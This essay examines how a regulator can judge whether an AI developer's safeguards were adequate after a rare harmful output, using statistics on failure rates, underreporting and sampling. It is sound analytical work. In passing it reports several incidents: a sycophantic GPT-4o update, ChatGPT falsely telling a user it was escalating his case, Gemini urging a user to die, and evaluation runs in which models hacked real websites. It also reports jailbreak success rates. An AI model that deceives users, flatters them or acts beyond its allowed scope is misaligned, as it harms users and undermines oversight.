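# Judging whether an AI developer's safeguards were adequate after a rare harmful failure

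## What does a regulator judge when it regulates safety systems instead of outputs?

Systems-based regulation holds a company responsible for how it finds and reduces risk, not for each item of content it carries or produces. The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates the largest online platforms and search engines this way, and some newer laws do the same for developers of artificial intelligence. Under such a law, a regulator does not establish a breach merely by finding a harmful output, meaning a response or action by an AI model that falls in a defined class of serious harm. Any breach lies in the developer's safeguards, which are everything it does to prevent, detect, limit and correct harmful outputs, including training, filters, monitoring, testing and staffing.

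The hard cases arise because AI models answer so many requests. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Suppose a model that answers a billion requests a day gives one user a seriously dangerous answer. The safeguards may have been poor, or they may have been good and this was the rare request that got through. The regulator has to decide which, but can't tell from the output alone.

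### Three kinds of rule

A legislature that wants fewer harmful outputs can make the developer liable for each one, so that when someone is harmed, a court decides whether the developer must pay. The court considers the quality of the safeguards only if the standard is negligence rather than strict liability, and then only as it bears on the harm to that claimant. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes liability as one way to align a firm's incentives with the public's, but one that is sometimes insufficient on its own, as with pollution.

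The legislature can instead require a level of performance. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) describes such rules as setting a goal and letting firms work out how to reach it. For an AI model, the goal might be at most one severe output per hundred million requests. Whether a developer complied would then depend only on its rate of severe outputs, regardless of how much it did to prevent them.

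The legislature can instead require the company to manage its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and they note that other scholars call much the same thing "systems-based." The company must study its risks and write a plan for reducing them. Usually it must also carry out the plan and keep records. The regulator inspects the plan and how well the company carries it out.

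American meat inspectors, for example, used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and write down how often they would check it and what they would do if a reading exceeded the limit. The plant chooses the limits. Inspectors may review the plan and the records, and may also take their own samples. A plant can break the rules by having a deficient plan or by shipping contaminated food, so a regulator can impose a management duty and still keep other kinds of rules. Massachusetts required much less in its law on toxic chemicals. Firms had to draw up a plan for reducing their use of the chemicals and have an authorised planner certify it, but they did not have to follow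 the plan.

### Why legislators choose management duties

Coglianese and Lazer say the choice depends on how much it costs the government to measure the outputs it cares about and how alike the firms are. A performance standard suits outputs that are cheap to measure, and a rule that prescribes particular equipment or methods suits similar firms with stable technology. Both work badly when outputs are costly to measure and the firms differ or keep changing. The case for management duties is strongest then, because the firm knows far more than the regulator about how its conduct leads to harm.

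Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is such a case. Models vary in design, change quickly and have an open-ended range of uses, and the outputs of concern can be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions. Regulators can give a car's braking system the same test whether or not it uses AI, and a legislature could require chatbots to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with crisis line details.

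Another reason to regulate safety systems is that disasters are rare. A plant can run for decades without one and still be dangerous, so an inspector would learn very little about any single plant from a count of disasters. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators moved towards rules that require plants to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years.

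For online speech, there is also a legal obstacle. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation on providers to monitor what they transmit or store, which is hard to reconcile with holding them responsible for every item. Complaints about individual decisions do not fill the gap. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) points out that users can appeal the removal of a post but cannot appeal many of the most important parts of content moderation, and that individual rights do not capture every interest society has in how content is moderated.

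If measuring outputs was too expensive when the legislature chose the rule, it will probably still be too expensive when the regulator has to enforce it. The regulator must judge the quality of management instead, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as good management is ambiguous. There is some evidence that regulating management reduces harm. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in American states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the introduction of hazard planning for food. But those results cover many facilities, and they do not show that a regulator can tell, after one accident, whether one company's management was good enough.

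### Four senses of "adequate"

Adequate safeguards are safeguards good enough under the legal standard that applies, judged on what the developer knew or should have known before the failure. That still leaves room for several different tests, and a regulator could mean any of these:

- The developer followed the procedure it had promised. Logs and records can mostly settle this.
- The design was sound, given what people in the field knew beforehand. This takes technical judgement about which risks a competent developer would have seen and which defences were available.
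- The remaining failure rate was low enough. This is a fact about the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone knew it at the time, and evidence about it has to come from outputs or from a credible way of predicting them.
- The response to the failure was prompt. Here the evidence is a timeline of when the developer learned of the problem, when it limited the damage and when it fixed the cause.

A hypothetical developer promises to test each new model with 50,000 hostile prompts before release. It runs the tests in English and files the results. Its engineers have warned that the filter misses the same requests in Swahili, but nobody has acted on the warning. A user then obtains a dangerous answer in Swahili, and the developer closes the gap within three hours. The developer kept its promise and responded quickly, but the design was unsound because it had left a known gap open. Nobody can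 tell the failure rate from these facts, and it could be tiny across all requests if very few people make such requests in Swahili.

Conversely, a developer may use the best known defences and still fail more often than the public will accept. The main dispute is then whether it should have released the model. A quick repair is welcome, but it does not make the earlier design adequate.

### The duties in the Digital Services Act

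The EU's Digital Services Act dates from 2022 and remains in force, according to the legal database EUR-Lex (2026). Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide annual turnover and that ChatGPT joined the list of designated services in August 2026.

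Article 34 covers risk assessment. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, providers must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union". These are risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", with "algorithmic systems" expressly among them, or from "the use made of their services". Systemic risk here means a listed kind of societal harm, and the list has four entries:

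- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must consider each risk's "severity and probability". They must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years. After a failure, these documents are important evidence of what the provider knew and when.

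Article 35 requires providers to reduce the risks they find by adopting "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures, tailored to the specific systemic risks identified". They must do so "with particular consideration to the impacts of such measures on fundamental rights". The article lists possible measures, including changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, and adding resources for content moderation. Providers do not have to adopt all of them.

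Article 37 requires providers to undergo independent audits "at their own expense and at least once a year". The audits cover compliance with Articles 34 and 35 and the Act's other due diligence duties. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A provider that receives anything short of "positive" has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

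This wording does not commit a regulator to a single test of adequacy. "Diligently" describes conduct, which suggests judging procedure and design. Recital 86, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports that reading. Under it, providers should deploy "the necessary means" to mitigate risks, and what is proportionate depends partly on their economic capacity. "Effective" suggests judging results. A provider can argue that a measure was effective if it was reasonably likely to work. A critic can reply that a measure that barely reduced the harm was not effective, whatever anyone expected of it. The text seems to allow both readings, and neither Article 34 nor Article 35 gives a figure for a tolerable failure rate. Promptness is also relevant, because Article 35's list of possible measures mentions how quickly and how well providers process notices about illegal content.

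The Commission has largely had to work out what these words mean through its investigations of particular platforms. Eder would prefer that it not set the substantive standards itself, because freedom of expression binds public bodies directly. Eder proposes that civil society groups refine the standards over successive rounds of assessment and review. That may well be right for contested speech, but it is less convincing for a narrow class of output that nearly everyone agrees is dangerous, where a developer could fairly ask to know in advance what failure rate the regulator will tolerate.

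Under recital 41, the due diligence duties are "independent from the question of liability of providers". A company might therefore have to compensate the victim of a single output without having breached Article 34 or 35, and it could breach both articles before anyone came to harm.

### A running example

Suppose a model answers one billion requests a day, and the regulator is concerned with one defined class of severe output, such as usable instructions for building a bomb. The failure rate is the probability that a request leads to such an output, and exposure is the number of requests the system handles in a given period. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures. Suppose also that a system with adequate safeguards fails once in 10⁹ requests on average, while one with inadequate safeguards fails once in 10⁷.

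| | Adequate safeguards | Inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁷ |
| Expected failures in a day | 1 | 100 |
| Expected failures in a year | 365 | 36,500 |
| Expected failures in a test of one million requests | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A failure of either system is a tail event, meaning it is so improbable per request that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it, though it may be quite likely across all the requests the system handles. Even the inadequate system would fail only about once, on average, in ten tests of a million requests each.

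The adequate system still produces the severe output about once a day. The legislature would have to decide whether that is tolerable, and for some kinds of harm it surely would not be. The figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The example also measures adequacy by the failure rate alone and assumes that every request is equally likely to fail. In practice, most requests are innocuous, while a few come from people who have worked hard to get past the safeguards, so a real system's failure rate depends heavily on who is using it and what they are trying to do.

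## How much does one harmful output reveal about the safeguards?

A regulator that learns of one severe output has to judge how surprising that output would be if the safeguards were good. Hospital investigators face the same problem when they suspect a nurse or doctor of killing patients. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that these investigators must also consider whether the deaths could plausibly have happened without any crime, whereas in most murder cases it is clear that somebody was killed.

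### The chance of at least one failure

Call the failure rate p and the exposure N. One request avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If requests fail independently of each other, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, which for a very small p is almost exactly e^(−Np). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − e^(−Np)

Here Np is the expected number of failures. In the running example, it is 1 per day for the adequate system, so the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 0.63. For the inadequate system it is 100 per day, so at least one failure a day is practically certain.

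The likelihood ratio puts the two systems side by side. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the safeguards are inadequate than if they are adequate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to weigh the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help at all. Here are the ratios for the news that at least one failure has happened:

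| Period | Requests | Chance if adequate | Chance if inadequate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.095 | 95 |
| One day | 1 billion | 0.63 | almost 1 | 1.6 |
| 30 days | 30 billion | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1.0 |

The regulator multiplies the ratio by the odds it gave, before the failure, that the safeguards were inadequate. Suppose it thought there was a 10% chance of this, which is odds of 1 to 9. A failure in the pilot raises the probability to about 91%. A failure in the first day of full service raises it only to 15%, and a failure some time in the first month leaves it at 10%.

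One failure is strong evidence against a system that has handled few requests and weak evidence against one that has handled billions. Crash counts for self-driving cars raise the same problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a crash count is not an estimate of risk until someone defines the exposure behind it, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

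### The count is more informative

Now suppose the regulator can see every failure and there was exactly one in a day. The adequate system has a 37% chance of producing that result. The inadequate system has almost no chance, since it would fail about 100 times a day on average. A complete count of one is therefore overwhelming evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Kaur finds the same effect in test results. Once a test is long enough, a single harmful output favours the hypothesis that the model is safer, because a less safe model would have produced more.

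In the running example, exactly one failure in about 47 million requests, or a little over an hour of traffic, favours neither system. Over a full day, 21 failures favour one system and 22 favour the other. Near that threshold, each extra failure matters a lot because it multiplies the ratio by 100.

A regulator may not have two particular rates in mind and may just want to know what rates fit the count. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the exact 95% limits. (The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events.) When someone observes one failure, the interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.57. The top is 220 times the bottom, so one failure leaves the rate very uncertain. But even a range that wide can rule something out:

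- One failure in a day of a billion requests fits any rate from about 1 in 40 billion to 1 in 180 million. The inadequate system, at 1 in 10 million, is outside the range.
- One failure in a pilot of a million requests fits any rate from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. Now the adequate system is outside it.

### Most failures never become known

Regulators do not see every failure, and they probably see very few of those that occur in private chatbot conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps by which a failure reaches a public database, and many failures drop out at each one. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report.

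Mengesha and colleagues compared recorded cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the United States with an estimate of how often chatbots failed in this way. A database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gave them three individual cases for 2025 after they removed duplicates and general commentary. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations that year. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the recorded cases had mostly ended in physical harm. The estimate is also rough, because it applies OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. Still, nobody could have estimated a total close to 4 million from the three cases without outside information.

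By the same estimates, bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Exposure matters here because the number of bad responses per conversation fell even though the total rose.

Medicine has much better reporting systems, yet they still miss most harmful drug reactions. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies, in which the median share of harmful reactions that went unreported was 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which doctors and others reported 4% to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 72% of patients with severe skin reactions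 had a report on file.

Let d be the chance that a failure becomes known. The expected number of *known* failures is then Npd, which changes the earlier arithmetic in two ways.

If d is small and the regulator knows what it is, a single known failure can be strong evidence again. If one failure in a thousand comes to light, whichever system is running, a day of a billion requests provides only as much evidence as a pilot of a million in which every failure is visible. A known failure on the first day then has a ratio of about 95. The ratio falls to about 32 for a failure some time in the first month and 3 for one some time in the first year. So a developer cannot dismiss a reported failure just by pointing to its heavy traffic.

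The regulator usually doesn't know d, and d can differ between developers. An adequate system whose failures come to light half the time has one known failure every two days. An inadequate system that fails a hundred times as often has the same number of known failures if only one in 200 comes to light.

d probably does vary this much. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data typically reflect how people report more than how often things go wrong, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, draws almost entirely on English-language media. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. Incident counts can therefore penalise the wrong developer, because a company that looks hard for its own failures and publishes them will have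 a worse count than one that does neither.

The number of known failures also depends on how thoroughly the company looks for them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found three security incidents when it reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, these involved hacking real websites, and Anthropic had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

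Unlike news reports, that review also had a denominator, the total number of runs. If each of the three incidents was a single run and the review missed none, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 runs. But in a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents.

Without a complete search, a regulator can try to set limits on the share of failures that go unreported and use those limits to bound the failure rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes bounds of this kind, which widen as the unreported share grows. At the levels of underreporting seen in medicine, they would be very wide.

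### People search where failure is likely

Journalists, researchers and campaigners deliberately look for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested the product extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran 420 multi-turn attacks on consumer chatbots, and in 145 of them the chatbot generated the harmful content in full.

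That is a failure rate of 35% per deliberate attack, not per request. To work out the rate per request, the regulator needs to know how common such attacks are in real traffic. If they make up one request in ten million, a model that handles a billion requests a day faces 100 attacks and fails about 35 times a day. If they make up one in a billion, it fails about once every three days.

A successful attack is strong evidence of poor safeguards only if it would rarely succeed against good ones. In Kaur's illustrative figures, an attack method that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 9 when it succeeds. If it instead works on 85% of safe models, the ratio is barely above 1. A journalist with enough time and skill will often get a reportable harmful output from either kind of model.

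The effort therefore matters, and people who publish failures should say how many attempts they made. A dangerous answer to the first plain question is much more worrying than one that took an expert a month to get. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from an expert count as one trial if each is based on the reply to the last.

### Failures come in clusters

Failures often aren't independent, though the formula at the start assumed they were, and one conversation can contain many. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to reduce her medication. According to the complaint, as reported in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026), she raised concerns several times and described physical symptoms, and the chatbot kept reassuring her. If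 so, the harmful outputs were not independent signs of a high failure rate, because each bad answer made the next more likely.

A model update can also cause a burst of failures across millions of conversations. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An average failure rate for that April would not describe the days with the faulty update or the days without it. A prompt that gets past the safeguards and spreads online would also produce a burst, because it would change what users ask.

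Clustering can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose failures in the running example come in bursts of 100, each from one shared prompt, while the long-run averages stay the same. The adequate system now has a burst about once every 100 days, and the inadequate system has about one a day. If the regulator observes 100 failures in a day and wrongly treats them as independent, it gets a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁵⁷ in favor of inadequacy, rather than the ratio of about 37 it would get by correctly treating them as one burst.

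A day without failures is also weaker evidence of adequate safeguards when failures come in bursts, because the inadequate system has such a day 37% of the time. If failures were independent, one such day would be nearly conclusive.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples made up of similar items, and Kaur applies it to safety tests. The correction divides the nominal sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size. Nobody is likely to know ρ for reported incidents. A simpler approach is to group the failures by cause and count the causes, then look separately at how long each cause lasted before the developer stopped it.

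### Evidence of rate and evidence of mechanism

An incident can also show how the failure happened, such as whether a particular control was missing, broken or switched off. This can be worth knowing even if the overall failure rate remains as uncertain as before.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to "please die". CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes a statement in which Google said that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Gemini had safety filters for such messages. The statement does not identify one that failed, so an outsider can't tell whether a filter was absent or was working normally and missed the message.

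The output was apparently not a complete fluke, since PPC Land describes screenshots in which a user answered "But I don't want to" and Gemini produced further drafts urging the user to die. Kaur points out that reproducing a harmful output is very good evidence that a model can produce it. But the adequate system in the running example can also produce severe outputs, so showing that a model can fail this way doesn't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones unless the standard is that such a failure must never happen.

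The other incident involved no known harm. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

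Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything the contractors and staff had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring about the rate of harmful outputs, though contractors may not behave like the public. The incident still reflects badly on the safeguards, because an important control was off for eleven months on a whole class of traffic, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Sampling from the public chatbot would never have found this. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of the same kind were now more likely.

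Evidence of how the failure happened still has to be weighed, because careful developers also make mistakes and a system with several layers of defence may remain adequate when one of them breaks. The regulator has to ask how often a competent developer would leave such a gap open for so long, and there are no good figures for that. Comparing developers by their known failures could also mislead, because Anthropic published this one and its competitors may have similar ones that they have not found or disclosed.

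In other cases, the control that failed is known. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok gave responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and bypassed the review process for such changes. This one incident was enough to show that the review process could be bypassed.

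After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not included one for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats this as a sign that the company released the update prematurely. The missing test alone would be fairly weak evidence of that, because no developer tests for everything. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while and that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the results of the tests OpenAI did run, and of a trial with a small number of users, looked good.

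A single user's records can sometimes supply this kind of evidence. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had persuaded that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those transcripts. When Brooks asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review. One case is almost no evidence of how many users have such conversations, but it gives a regulator reason to ask OpenAI what happened to messages that its tools could flag and how a user in trouble was supposed to reach a person.

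Finding out how the safeguards failed usually requires the developer's logs, and sometimes tests with prompts similar to the one that produced the harmful output. Estimating how often they fail requires a large, well-chosen sample.

### Does a catastrophic failure count for more?

This reasoning may seem too lenient for the worst harms. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, surely that should count against the developer, however rare such outputs are.

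The severity of a harmful output mainly affects how strict the standard should be. A legislature could decide that outputs of this kind must not happen more than once in 10¹² requests, which is about once in three years at a billion requests a day. A system that fails once in 10⁹ requests would then be inadequate even before it hurt anyone. A single failure would also be much stronger evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, because the regulator would be comparing different rates. At least one failure in a day is about 630 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10⁹ as at 1 in 10¹². If the two rates and the chance of discovery stay the same, a failure that kills a thousand people has the same likelihood ratio as one that harms nobody.

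Severity also affects how sure a regulator should be before it acts. Kaur considers a case where releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even. Release is then justified only if the evidence of safety shifts those odds by a factor of 100. A regulator facing those stakes and odds had reason to restrict the model before any accident. After an accident, it may reasonably restrict the model even if the safeguards were probably adequate. That would be a precaution, though, and the regulator would still need evidence that the developer broke its duties before finding that it did.

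## How many outputs must be sampled to show that failures are rare?

In outcome sampling, a regulator or developer draws outputs at random and judges each one, rather than waiting for reports of failures. This avoids the main weakness of incident reports, because whoever draws the sample knows how many outputs it contains. But when failures are very rare, nearly every output in the sample is harmless, and someone must judge an enormous number of outputs to show that the failure rate is low.

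### The rule of three

Suppose someone judges n randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, near enough. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n sampled outputs contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100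 patients without a death can be confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

Here is what the rule requires for an AI model, assuming that a reviewer spends one minute on each output and works 2,000 hours a year:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean outputs needed | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 10⁷ | 30 million | 250 years |
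| Below 1 in 10⁹ | 3 billion | 25,000 years |

Three billion outputs is three days of traffic in the running example. The model would also have to fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. The chance that three billion outputs contain no failures is only 5% if the model fails exactly once in 10⁹ requests, and 74% if it fails once in 10¹⁰. Testers can reduce the number of outputs needed by concentrating on risky requests or extrapolating from milder failures, but both methods require further assumptions.

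A regulator that only wants to know whether it has the adequate or the inadequate system of the running example can usually find out with 30 million outputs. A sample of that size would contain no failures 97% of the time for the adequate system and 5% of the time for the inadequate one. The larger sample of three billion is needed to show that the adequate system fails as rarely as its developer believes.

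The upper limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. A million clean outputs give a limit of three failures per million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. That figure comes entirely from the size of the test, so a clean test ten times larger would cut it to 300 without any change to the model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty instead.

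### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft. The usual requirement for a critical system in a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

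*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the system would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. The calculation assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a failure and that a test takes as long as real operation. If the chance varies over time, even more testing is necessary.

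Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by a different route. They start with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge about the software, and assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that testing resembles real use. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a period without failures gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also have none. If we count requests instead of hours, 30 million requests without a failure give about a 3% chance that the next billion will have none.

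Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that knowledge. In one of their examples, someone wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but is only willing to test it for a thousand. That person has to more or less believe from the start that the software can run that long. Such a belief would have to rest on analysis of the design, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses used to authorise dangerous systems are "so often wrong".

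Calculating the failure rate from the reliability of each layer of defence, instead of sampling outputs, would probably give too low a figure, because an output that gets past one filter is more likely to get past the others. Three filters that each miss one harmful output in a thousand would all miss the same one only once in a billion if their misses were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones.

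Moderate testing also cannot establish that two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli imagine a pair that fails together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often. A hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

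AI models can be tested more quickly than flight controls. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly. A system that gets one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot's requests are mostly separate from each other, and its developer can run many copies at once, so a company that already serves a billion requests a day could produce three billion outputs.

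Someone must still decide which outputs are harmful. Butler and Finelli noted in passing that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible, and that this had increased the importance of doubts about the test oracle, the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. They also rejected the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For requirements beyond that limit, they saw only a few honest options: deploying with limited confidence, not deploying, or openly accepting a less stringent requirement as a political decision about risk.

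### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

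This is a best case. It assumes that there are no deaths, that every mile carries the same risk and that the human death rate is a known, fixed benchmark. But the human rate was 1.73 as recently as 1994. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. For less severe events, the same method requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

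Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since driven nearly that far. Its own safety analysis (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a report that gives a total of 271 million by September. The company calculates that it had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes where about 50 were expected, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes. But the category includes serious injuries as well as deaths, and the evidence comes from public roads after the cars had entered service. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

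Rarer failures take more data to assess, as Waymo's figures for Atlanta show. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Crashes that set off an airbag or caused any injury are more common, and the Atlanta data already show a statistically significant reduction in those.

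### Did the fix work?

After a failure, the developer will usually change something and announce that such failures are now rarer. To check this, a regulator has to compare the failure rates before and after the change, which also requires sampling many outputs.

Suppose the regulator judges equal numbers of outputs before and after the fix. If the fix did nothing, each failure is equally likely to fall in either period. If it halved the failure rate, about a third of the failures should fall in the later period. Telling a third from a half takes roughly 70 failures in total, about 47 before the fix and 23 after. With that many, the regulator has an 80% chance of detecting a halving if it is real (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of detecting a change that did not happen.

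For a model that starts at one failure in 10⁷ requests, this means judging about 470 million outputs before the fix and the same number after it. For a model that starts at one in 10⁹, it means judging every output for 47 days before the fix and 47 days after it. Kalra and Paddock calculate a similarly large requirement for cars. Their fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 80% power that its death rate is 20% below the human rate.

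Large improvements are easier to confirm. Confirming that a fix cut the failure rate tenfold takes only about nine failures in total. So a regulator can reasonably expect a developer to show that it has nearly eliminated a fairly common failure, but not that it has slightly reduced a rare one.

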